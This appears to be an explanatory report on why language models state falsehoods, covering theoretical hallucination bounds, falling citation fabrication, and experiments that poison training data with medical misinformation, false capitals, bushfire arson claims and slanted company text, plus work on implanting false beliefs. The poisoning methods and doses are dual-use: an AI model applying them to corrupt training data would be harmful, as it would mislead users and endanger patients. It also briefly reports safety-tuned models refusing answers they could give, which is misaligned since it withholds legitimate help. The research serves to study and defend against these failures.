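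Below the threshold, models rely on the general pattern of a reference. The smallest Llama gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and a "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. In intermediate cases, models often recall a real paper but get one of its details wrong. SourceVerify fully confirmed 30 percent of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 72 percent from the largest one.

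These results are correlational. Newer models tend to be larger and to have better training data, and nobody in this study varied how often a fact appeared while holding the model fixed. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of size from that of other improvements. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on them. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and size explained 91 percent of the variation in accuracy among 93 models from 19 developers.

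Li then asked whether newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size. Newer models clearly do better on reasoning tests, and by one widely cited estimate, the size needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that pace, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. It rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero.

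A model cannot work out when a particular museum opened the way it can work out the answer to an algebra problem. Even if it can narrow the year down to 500 possibilities, it still has to store about nine bits of information to pick the right one, and estimates of model capacity range from roughly two to four bits per parameter. The hardest questions asked for the research field and one real piece of work of computer scientists with between 10 and 50 citations, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer them reliably.

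So there is good evidence that scale lets models recover rare facts, and that cleverer training has not so far been a substitute for it. But Li's scoring counts correct answers without penalising wrong ones, so it measures how much a model has learned. A model that has learned more may still make up answers about facts it hasn't learned.

### Why a base model invents answers

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model has to invent some answers if it fits its training text well in a particular statistical sense. Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general version by comparing the task of writing valid statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging sounds easier, since it requires assessing only one statement, while writing requires avoiding every invalid one.

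Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains only statements from V. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can sit this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call its share of mistakes on the test err_iiv, for "is it valid". The model's rate of errors when it writes, err, then satisfies

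$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that consists of statements the model would accept and the share of the model's own output that does.

The inequality comes from adding two kinds of error. If the model accepts a share a of the errors in the test, it gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a share a of what it writes. If it also rejects valid statements that make up a share b of the training text, and δ is small, then statements it would reject make up about the same share b of its own writing. Only a small part of that writing can be valid, at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must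 be errors. The total error rate is therefore at least a + b, less the corrections, and a + b is twice err_iiv because valid statements and errors each make up half the test.

The inequality matters most when true statements can't be distinguished from false ones. For example, if the training text never gives a person's birthday, no classifier can tell the true date from the 364 false ones, and a model that states such birthdays will be wrong at a correspondingly high rate. The argument does not depend on the number of parameters or on predicting one word at a time.

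### The birthday case

For facts without any pattern, the bound becomes a number that one could in principle count in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random from a set of equally likely possibilities and independently of all other questions. The training text either gives this answer, always in the same wording, or says "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent, a model produced by any training method satisfies

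$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364 and the first correction is about half a percentage point.

The theorem uses the share of singletons to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Likewise, if singletons make up 20 percent of the birthday statements in a corpus, about 20 percent of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday is not in the corpus. The model can only guess at those, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. The theorem would therefore hold even for a model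 that had memorised every singleton, though models may also get singletons wrong for the reasons of capacity described above.

With a singleton rate of 20 percent and δ equal to zero, the corrections work out as follows. The last column comes from a companion result, in which Kalai and colleagues show that some calibrated model can keep its errors below a certain level:

| Birthday statements in the corpus | Error rate is at least | Some calibrated model achieves at most |
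|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no bound | 32.9% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

In a small corpus, the correction for sampling cancels out the whole bound. In a large one, the lower and upper bounds both approach 20 percent, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated base model can achieve.

The rate is a proportion of statements. If a corpus mentions 1,000 people's birthdays once each and another 1,000 people's birthdays nine times each, the rate is 10 percent, even though half the people's birthdays appear only once. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus discusses them. Someone who asks mostly about Einstein will see far fewer errors than the bound suggests, and someone researching a family tree will probably see more.

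Every statement in this imaginary corpus is true, so fact-checking the web before pretraining would not change the bound. Removing doubtful pages could even raise the singleton rate if it deleted one of only two correct mentions of someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which contains errors, to produce even higher error rates. This is a problem for anyone who expects cleaner text or size alone to be enough.

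### Where the bound gives way

The easiest way for a model to avoid errors is to say "I don't know". A model that has memorised every birthday in the corpus and abstains on everyone else makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is badly calibrated in the sense of δ. It would accept everything it writes, but about 20 percent of the statements in fresh text from the same source would be birthdays to which it gives zero probability. So δ is about 0.20, and subtracting it lowers the bound to zero.

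Pretraining penalizes a model that never guesses a birthday it doesn't know. If the model gives every date a probability of zero and the text then states the birthday, the cross-entropy loss is infinite. Spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of only 5.9. Kalai and colleagues make the point more generally. They multiply the probabilities of all the statements a model accepts by some factor, then rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. When the factor is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to it has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, and training should find that improvement.

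That argument applies when training has run to completion and the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. As evidence that real models behave this way, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and whose post-trained version was less so. I think this is weak support, because choosing among four options is quite different from recalling a birthday.

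Kalai and colleagues reject the claim, made by several earlier writers, that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training does not have to preserve calibration. They give a trivial counterexample, a program with a database of questions and a calculator that answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Whether developers can train a large model to do the same depends on whether it can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and on whether they stop using tests that score a guess above a blank.

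Facts that follow a pattern are exempt too. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors in arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen. Models still make mistakes on such questions, but better models can avoid them. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

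Most real facts are less predictable than sums but more predictable than birthdays. A Norwegian novelist is more likely to have been born in Bergen than in Lima, so a model that has never read about her can still guess better than chance. The theorem's assumption that all answers are equally likely rules this out. Relaxing that assumption should lower the error rate somewhat, but it can hardly matter for a dissertation title or a street address, because so many answers remain possible.

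*Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound in the original 2023 proof contains an error term that grows with the size of the corpus. The bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out, which is a problem for a result about models trained on most of the web. Kalai and Vempala had already removed this dependence, but only by adding an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are. The later theorem also avoids the problem, since its sampling correction shrinks as the corpus grows, but it relies on the assumption that answers are independent and equally likely.

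*Innovation* also separates two conclusions that people tend to confuse: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it does so at about the rate at which new facts turn up. Only the second yields a figure, such as 20 percent, that a developer could use to judge whether the problem is large enough to worry about.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) also stress that the original bound depends on calibration and on assumptions about the training distribution. They show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. An assistant that abstains on obscure people in effect gives up some of that range.

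The 2025 paper addresses a different criticism of its predecessor, whose analysis included neither questions nor the option to decline them. With both added, the result applies to something more like a chatbot, but it is still not a theorem about chatbots because the calibration term describes a model just after pretraining.

### Invented references in newer models

In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. Of the works it cited, 55 percent did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely made up citations.

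The two Stanford researchers retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including this one, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period. Of the 50 findings, 44 percent had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had grown stronger. The finding on invented citations was among those that had expired.

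A fifth of 55 percent is 11 percent, so the label alone would allow a good deal of invention, and Queen and Zou note that some models still invent. The best models are well below 11 percent. Stephen Turner (2026) describes the current frontier as at or near zero in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study.

The sharp fall in invented references is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theorem. They had already seen no statistical reason for pretraining to produce hallucinated references, because a publication tends to appear in the text more than once, and a model large enough to remember the repetitions could get the reference right. The fall is little evidence about birthdays that appear in one obituary or none.

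The fall in fabricated citations counts against the pessimistic view that early fabrications showed a permanent flaw in text prediction. But at least three changes could have caused the fall, and they have different implications for the dispute over scale.

Larger models remember more references. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 scored 0.43, 0.62 and 0.76. OpenAI doesn't disclose their sizes, but the names presumably reflect their order of size. The instruction to provide only a list left almost no room for abstaining, so the rise is hard to attribute to caution. Li's finding that models of a fixed size have hardly improved at recalling rare facts also suggests that size matters.

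Post-training can raise or lower how much of that knowledge reaches the user. A fine-tuned version of the largest Llama scored 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the base model. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 0.45, well below the 0.61 of the Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Reasoning before answering raised the score of the smallest Qwen3 model tested but lowered the scores of the two larger ones.

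Post-training probably matters more in a literature review than in a required list of ten works, because the model can choose what to cite. It can cite well-known works, leave out papers it recalls poorly, or indicate uncertainty, all of which reduce made-up citations without adding knowledge. Li found that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of what some heavily safety-tuned models could otherwise answer, so such training can greatly affect what users see.

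A third possible explanation for a low rate of fabricated references is search. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a Singapore university library, found that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. A chatbot with web access can do something similar. If it does, a low fabrication rate is weak evidence of what the model itself has learned.

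A falling rate of fabrication is consistent with each of these explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to run the same models with search switched off and count omissions separately from errors. Existing results do suggest that more than one factor contributed. When Smith and colleagues made models answer from memory, references from Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tested, had an average authenticity score of 0.92. Those references were much better than the templates produced by the smallest models, and size is the most likely reason. But some details were still wrong or unconfirmed, and getting from there to almost no invented references probably took some combination of search and learning when to leave a reference out.

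The remaining failures are where one would expect them if reliability depends on how often the web repeats a fact. Queen and Zou found that models still hallucinated in niche domains and invented names for software packages, though less than before.

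## Falsehoods the web repeats

Models usually get obscure birthdays wrong because too little text mentions them, whereas popular falsehoods are discussed in plenty of text, much of it wrong. The case for truth-checking depends on models learning such falsehoods easily enough to matter. TruthfulQA cannot show how easily they do, because nobody knows how often each myth or its correction appeared in the tested models' training text. Researchers can control both frequencies by writing false documents themselves and adding a known amount to the training text.

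### Raising the share of false text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, worked with Qwen2.5, a family of open Chinese models, in four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model continued pretraining, which is further next-word training of an existing model on new documents. Developers do the same thing to bring a model up to date. The new documents covered 52 well-established facts, each paired with one plausible wrong answer, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal. The passages imitated news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum threads, social media posts and academic prose. Only the share of passages with the wrong answer varied:

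| Share of added passages that were false | Responses with the planted wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | above 55%, peaking at about 64% |

Another 25 to 35 percent of responses typically matched neither answer, and this proportion changed little with the dose. So the false passages mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones. This is worse for users than indecisive answers would be, because users get no sign that anything has changed.

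The change also tended to be sudden, coming after a long stretch of training in which the model favoured the right answer. With entirely false text, a shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A developer who tested the model just before the change could easily conclude that the new text had done no harm.

Size gave no protection within this range, since the peak of 64 percent came from the largest model. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the many true statements in the original pretraining might be expected to hold them in place. The effect was weaker across languages. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became rarer, but the models gave more ambiguous answers and fewer of the planted ones.

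Early in training, the 7-billion-parameter model could produce explanations for the falsehoods it had learned. It wrote that helium has the atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus" (the right number is 2). Later its explanations degenerated, in one case into "5 × 6 = 25" repeated ten times. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell sharply. The longest and heaviest training evidently damaged the models in general, so it is a poor guide to the effects of an ordinary update.

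The added text was also unlike any web crawl, because it contained only these 52 facts, each in hundreds of versions. Where true passages outnumbered false ones by nine to one, training instilled few falsehoods, and a supporter of scale could fairly cite that result.

### Small doses in a medical corpus

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine the best-known experiment with much smaller doses of misinformation. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from a US health agency, summarises their finding that even a small amount of medical misinformation in the training data can produce a model that could endanger patients.

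The data came from the Pile, a popular open training corpus. According to the technology site TechSpot, the study's three medical subjects appeared in it more than 14 million times, across about 4.5 percent of its documents. Alber and colleagues made new versions of the corpus by replacing 0.5 or 1 percent of the information on one subject with machine-written misinformation. Models trained on these versions produced more misinformation on that subject and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

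Repeating particular answers as often as they appear in the training text can't explain that second effect. The false passages may have changed what the model had learned about medical writing in general, so that it continued other medical prompts as a careless source would.

The researchers then lowered the dose to 0.001 percent of training tokens, or one token in 100,000. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful completions at this dose, on prompts designed to provoke them. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information. The two figures need not conflict, because the first is an increase and the second is a total that includes errors a model trained on the unaltered corpus would also make.

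The effect of a false claim about a treatment depends mainly on its share of the text about that treatment, so its share of the whole corpus can be misleading. If the treatment takes up 0.01 percent of the corpus, a dose of 0.001 percent is a tenth of the training text about it. That would equal the lowest dose in the Qwen experiment, where false answers were uncommon but did occur.

The altered models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. These tests cover many subjects, so a handful of wrong claims about one branch of medicine barely affects the total score. Alber and colleagues had more success with a checker that compared the model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages, and about a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. Checking the training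 corpus would be much harder. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review written for health systems, describes comprehensive screening by experts as impractical and prohibitively expensive.

### Why direct questions are a poor audit

The obvious way to check whether a model has absorbed a falsehood is to ask it. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether the model's answer predicts how it behaves when it has to use the fact. They trained eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each country. They trained matched copies of the models on true statements.

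The direct test gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital and compared the probabilities it assigned to the true and false cities. The false city was more probable in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The second test was a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the true and false capitals. The model never saw the board, but answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital was one of four named cities. A fixed program then picked the city that best fit the answers. Any two cities called for different answers on four of the seven questions, so a single mistake could not change the result. For the false capital to beat the true one, the model's answers had to favor it on at least three of those four questions, or on two if a tie-break also favored it.

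The table compares five of the eight models. In the last two columns, the first figure comes from the copy trained on true statements and the second from the copy trained on false ones.

| Model | False capital wins direct test | False capital chosen in game | True capital chosen in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
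| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Across all eight, false training made the models choose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The models seem to have learned how to finish a certain kind of sentence much better than they learned to treat Berlin as the capital of France. In another test that fits this reading, Tian and Rizoiu asked three falsely trained models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the prompt required the models to name the capital first, they gave the false city's currency or continent on 63 of 231 questions. When the prompt asked only for the final answer, they did so once.

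A direct question can make a falsehood look more influential than it is, but it can also miss some of the damage. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, although it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program may pick a third city, a mistake that someone looking only for the planted error would overlook.

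False training can damage even facts that pass the direct test. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the facts that passed accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only about three boards. For the facts that passed, false training had reduced the true capital from roughly 100 million times as likely as the false one, per token, to about 1.2 times as likely, which explains the switches. A test that records only which city ranks first misses nearly all of that change.

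Broad benchmarks are even less sensitive to false training. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.31 points lower after false training than after truthful training, a gap that chance could explain. Both versions scored about four points below the original model, and most of that loss came from narrow retraining, whether the statements were true or not.

### The Australian bushfire posts

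Real misinformation usually combines a figure with a story, which makes it more complex than an invented capital. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, and only 24 of them were charged over alleged deliberately lit fires.

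Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral background text. The false passages made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens, compared with between a fifth and just over a third for the two smallest models in the capitals experiment. They ran each condition three times and gave each resulting model 12 open-ended prompts, for a total of 36 answers per condition.

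After training on the false posts, 15 of the 36 answers contained the false claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, yet the answers to those prompts contained 13 of the 15 false claims. The claim was most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine.

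Only seven of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others gave the number of people arrested for arson as 13, 18 or 133. These answers contain both kinds of failure, since the model had learned the story of the arrests but made up the number. A search for "183" would miss more than half of the 15 answers.

A further experiment separated the number from the wording. The researchers wrote passages that gave either 24 or 183 people, and described them either as charged over alleged deliberate fires or as arrested for arson. This table shows how many answers then asserted arson arrests, out of 12 in each case:

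| Wording of the passages | Passages gave 24 | Passages gave 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 | 0 |
| Arrested for arson | 7 | 8 |

The misleading wording alone led to answers that repeated the false story, even when the passage gave the correct number. Passages with the correct wording and the inflated number led to answers that included 183 but mentioned no arrests. Correcting only the figure in a misleading article would therefore have left its main claim intact.

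The models also kept overstating the number of people charged after they had mostly stopped giving the figure 183. In a separate set of questions about that number, replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 as training went on. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, both well above the true count of 24. Of the 96 results, the number that were wrong rose from 78 to 86 over the same period, often because 133 had replaced 183. Models trained on neutral text ended with 68 wrong results, and those trained on corrected posts with 48, so the posts don't account for all the errors.

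The corrected posts only partly fixed the problem. Models trained on them rarely claimed that people had been arrested for arson, but 18 of their 36 narrative answers gave a wrong number of people charged, about as many as for models trained on the false posts. They had learned the right relationship from the true text but made up the count.

The study covers one family of claims and a small model, and its three runs on false posts varied widely, with 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12. The gap between conditions is still large enough to take seriously, particularly since the dose of false posts was small.

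### Whether dilution protects a model

Supporters of scale have a good reply to most of this. In the capitals and bushfire experiments, as in the one by Churina and colleagues, researchers trained finished models on concentrated falsehoods, with little other text to counteract them. In ordinary pretraining, a falsehood is spread thinly through trillions of tokens, and the truth is usually somewhere in the same corpus.

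Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, provide some support for this reply. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting chosen passages into the text up to 256 times each. How well a model memorised a passage depended on the passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so models were less likely to memorise a password repeated the same number of times in a larger corpus. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. The study concerns memorisation of texts such as biographies, book extracts and test questions, not whether a model prefers a false claim to a true one.

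Adding more text to a corpus dilutes a falsehood only if the corpus grows faster than the number of copies of that falsehood. A leaked password may be diluted this way, but a larger crawl of the web also collects more copies of a popular myth. Forgetting is limited for a similar reason, because a popular myth keeps reappearing in the training data.

Removing a falsehood from later training text may not correct a model that has already learned it. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training their altered models on text that left out the affected countries, the models gave a false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true statements restored the right answers to direct questions. But in one version of the experiment, where false statements had earlier replaced every true one, the corrected models found the true capital on only 10.8 percent of game boards, slightly worse than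 chance. Models originally trained on true statements found it on 88.4 percent after the same correction.

When the original false training had kept true statements alongside the false ones, the corrected models reached 82.7 percent. That mix is closer to conditions on the web, and the result suggests that true statements in the same corpus limit the damage. But they don't help much against a falsehood that outnumbers them. For the two smallest models, the corpus kept 465 true statements about each capital. Adding 500 false ones made 52 percent of the statements false, and the false capital won 54.5 percent of direct comparisons. Adding 1,000 made 68 percent false, and the false capital won every comparison. That is close to what the bridge example predicts when all the wrong pages agree, even though these models had already learned the true capitals in pretraining.

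A more direct test of dilution has to start from the beginning of pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained five sizes of model from scratch on ordinary web text with a trace of slanted text mixed in. The slanted passages favoured one company over a rival, for instance Citroën over Renault. The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the increase over a model without slanted text, in percentage points, for four of the five sizes:

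| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% slanted | Base model, 0.1% slanted | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Results from the base models suggest that dilution is not a sufficient defence, since one slanted token in 100,000 was enough to shift them. Larger models shifted more at that proportion, though size may not be the whole reason. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw about 20 times as many slanted tokens as the smallest, even though the share was the same.

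The results favor larger models much more after post-training. The post-training examples contained no slanted text and weren't chosen to correct the slant. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. This fits Sutskever's emphasis on later training.

False facts may not fade in the same way. A model can lose a preference for one carmaker by becoming more even-handed, but a model that drops a false date still has to produce the right one. The largest model here was also small by current standards, and the test was the kind of direct comparison that missed damage in the capitals experiment.

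*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links the slant of some political answers to state-controlled media in the training data. In its audits of commercial models, prompts in Chinese drew more favourable responses about China's institutions and leaders than the same prompts in English. Post-training had evidently not removed the difference. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than older ones. These findings concern political slant rather than false facts, and a model that can complete a phrase may not endorse it in its answers. Still, the move to larger and newer models has not simply diluted this material.

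How much other text dilutes a falsehood also depends on the language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million articles from state media, found that these outlets supply up to 17.8 percent of all web text in Uyghur. If many of those articles repeated an official falsehood, it would be consistent, like the false rules that Krestnikov's models failed to filter out. A reader of Uyghur would also have much less other text to compare it with than a reader of English.

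## Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model could still favor the truth when more pages state a falsehood, because it doesn't have to give every page the same weight. An encyclopedia article about a bridge is more useful than an anonymous post for predicting what many other pages state about the bridge. Since training rewards good prediction, it might teach a model to rely more on encyclopedias than on anonymous posts, even without a fact-checker.

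Suppose that 10 reference works and 50 forum posts give the same wrong opening date, while 30 reference works and 10 posts give the right one. If a reference work counts w times as much as a post, the right date scores 30w + 10 and the wrong one 10w + 50, so the right date scores higher when w is greater than 2. Learned trust could therefore overcome a falsehood that most pages repeat, if training produces a large enough w and the trusted pages are mostly right.

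### Tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models learn which sources to trust, using sources that had no reputation outside the experiment. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave each person a meaningless alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Short definitions linked the aliases to the names, and each definition began with a random six-character tag that stood for its source.

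In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about those aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions with the reliable tag and never fitted those with the unreliable tag. If a definition tagged reliable linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described "xyz" as a queen. A definition tagged unreliable might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom.

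In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people, some with each tag. The definitions came without answers, so the model gained nothing in training by treating the two tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Its training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict the wording of both about equally well but made more use of definitions from the source with the better record.

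The effect was small, but it held up over 20 runs with new tags and aliases. It grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect that defining abc as Socrates conflicts with the answers only if it has already learned something about Socrates. This suggests that scale helps, since a larger model has learned more to compare a source against.

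A more direct question, "What is the name of xyz?", widened the gap between the two tags, but the model did better on aliases introduced with a previously unseen third tag than on those introduced with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did best on aliases introduced with the reliable tag.

The researchers can partly explain the main effect. Each training update moves the model's parameters in some direction. If the update from a definition points roughly the same way as the updates from questions about its alias, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, the two directions were closer for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on any of them. It is still unclear why.

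The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. The model ignored tags that gave no information about whether their definitions fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more readily than the unreliable source's true ones. A source's remaining errors are therefore more dangerous when it has a good record, and someone could build up that record deliberately.

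In an earlier experiment, reported in *Taken out of context* (2023), models trained on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two news sources. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unattributed descriptions that matched one of the sources. For the remaining chatbots, the models learned to give the more reliable source's answer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that models in such experiments infer a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains the rest of their training text.

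In these experiments, "reliable" means only that a source agrees with other training text. If most pages repeat a myth, a source that repeats it counts as more reliable than one that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model this way, through "consistent-seeming support". They also used only toy data, so the size of w in ordinary pretraining is unknown.

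### Source markers and junk text

A domain name is the obvious equivalent of a tag on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much such a marker helps a model store facts from a mostly useless corpus. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, which included details such as each person's birth date, university and employer, and estimated how many bits of this knowledge each model stored.

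In the mixed corpora, one token in eight came from useful biographies, which the model saw at least 100 times each. The other seven came from junk, usually biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so large that each person appeared less than once on average. The table compares the useful knowledge stored per parameter with that of models trained without junk on 100 exposures:

| Junk in the corpus | Exposures to each useful biography | Useful knowledge stored |
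|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | about 33% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 77% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | about 50% |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | about 100% |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | about 100% |

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. The model learned which passages were worth storing from prediction alone, without being told what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare adding the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph.

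This is good evidence that models can learn which sources contain useful knowledge, but we can infer little from it about how they handle conflicting claims. The junk biographies were useless but not false, and they described different people, so they didn't contradict the useful ones. The marker helped the model select what to store, but a model trained on web text also has to select between, for example, two dates for the same bridge. In the last row of the table, highly repetitive junk did no harm because facts about 1,000 people take up little of the model's capacity, but highly repeated falsehoods are the ones a model is most likely to learn.

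Source markers also help on real web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's full URL placed before the text needed only 60 billion tokens to match the average score of ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels brought no noticeable gain. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores can also speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. These gains are in average performance across a range of tasks, and neither experiment tested how models handle conflicting claims from different sources.

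Markers may hurt the performance of chatbots, whose users often ask short questions that name no source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars to show that models trained with markers were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they caught up and did better on downstream tasks.

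Markers also give developers some control over which writers a model imitates. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a 2019 model called CTRL was the first to be trained on documents that opened with codes such as their source domain. A user could steer the output by starting a prompt with one of these codes. The training objective doesn't specify whether a model should answer like a reference work or a forum post. The codes partly settle this, but only because a person has chosen the source.

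### Implanted beliefs

Most documents carry looser signs of authority than a tag, such as the name of a university or a professor. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such signs matter as part of a study of how to deliberately implant false facts in models, which could be useful in safety research. For each of 24 falsehoods, a language model wrote a detailed account of a world in which the falsehood was true, then wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed each set with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter assistant, on each mixture.

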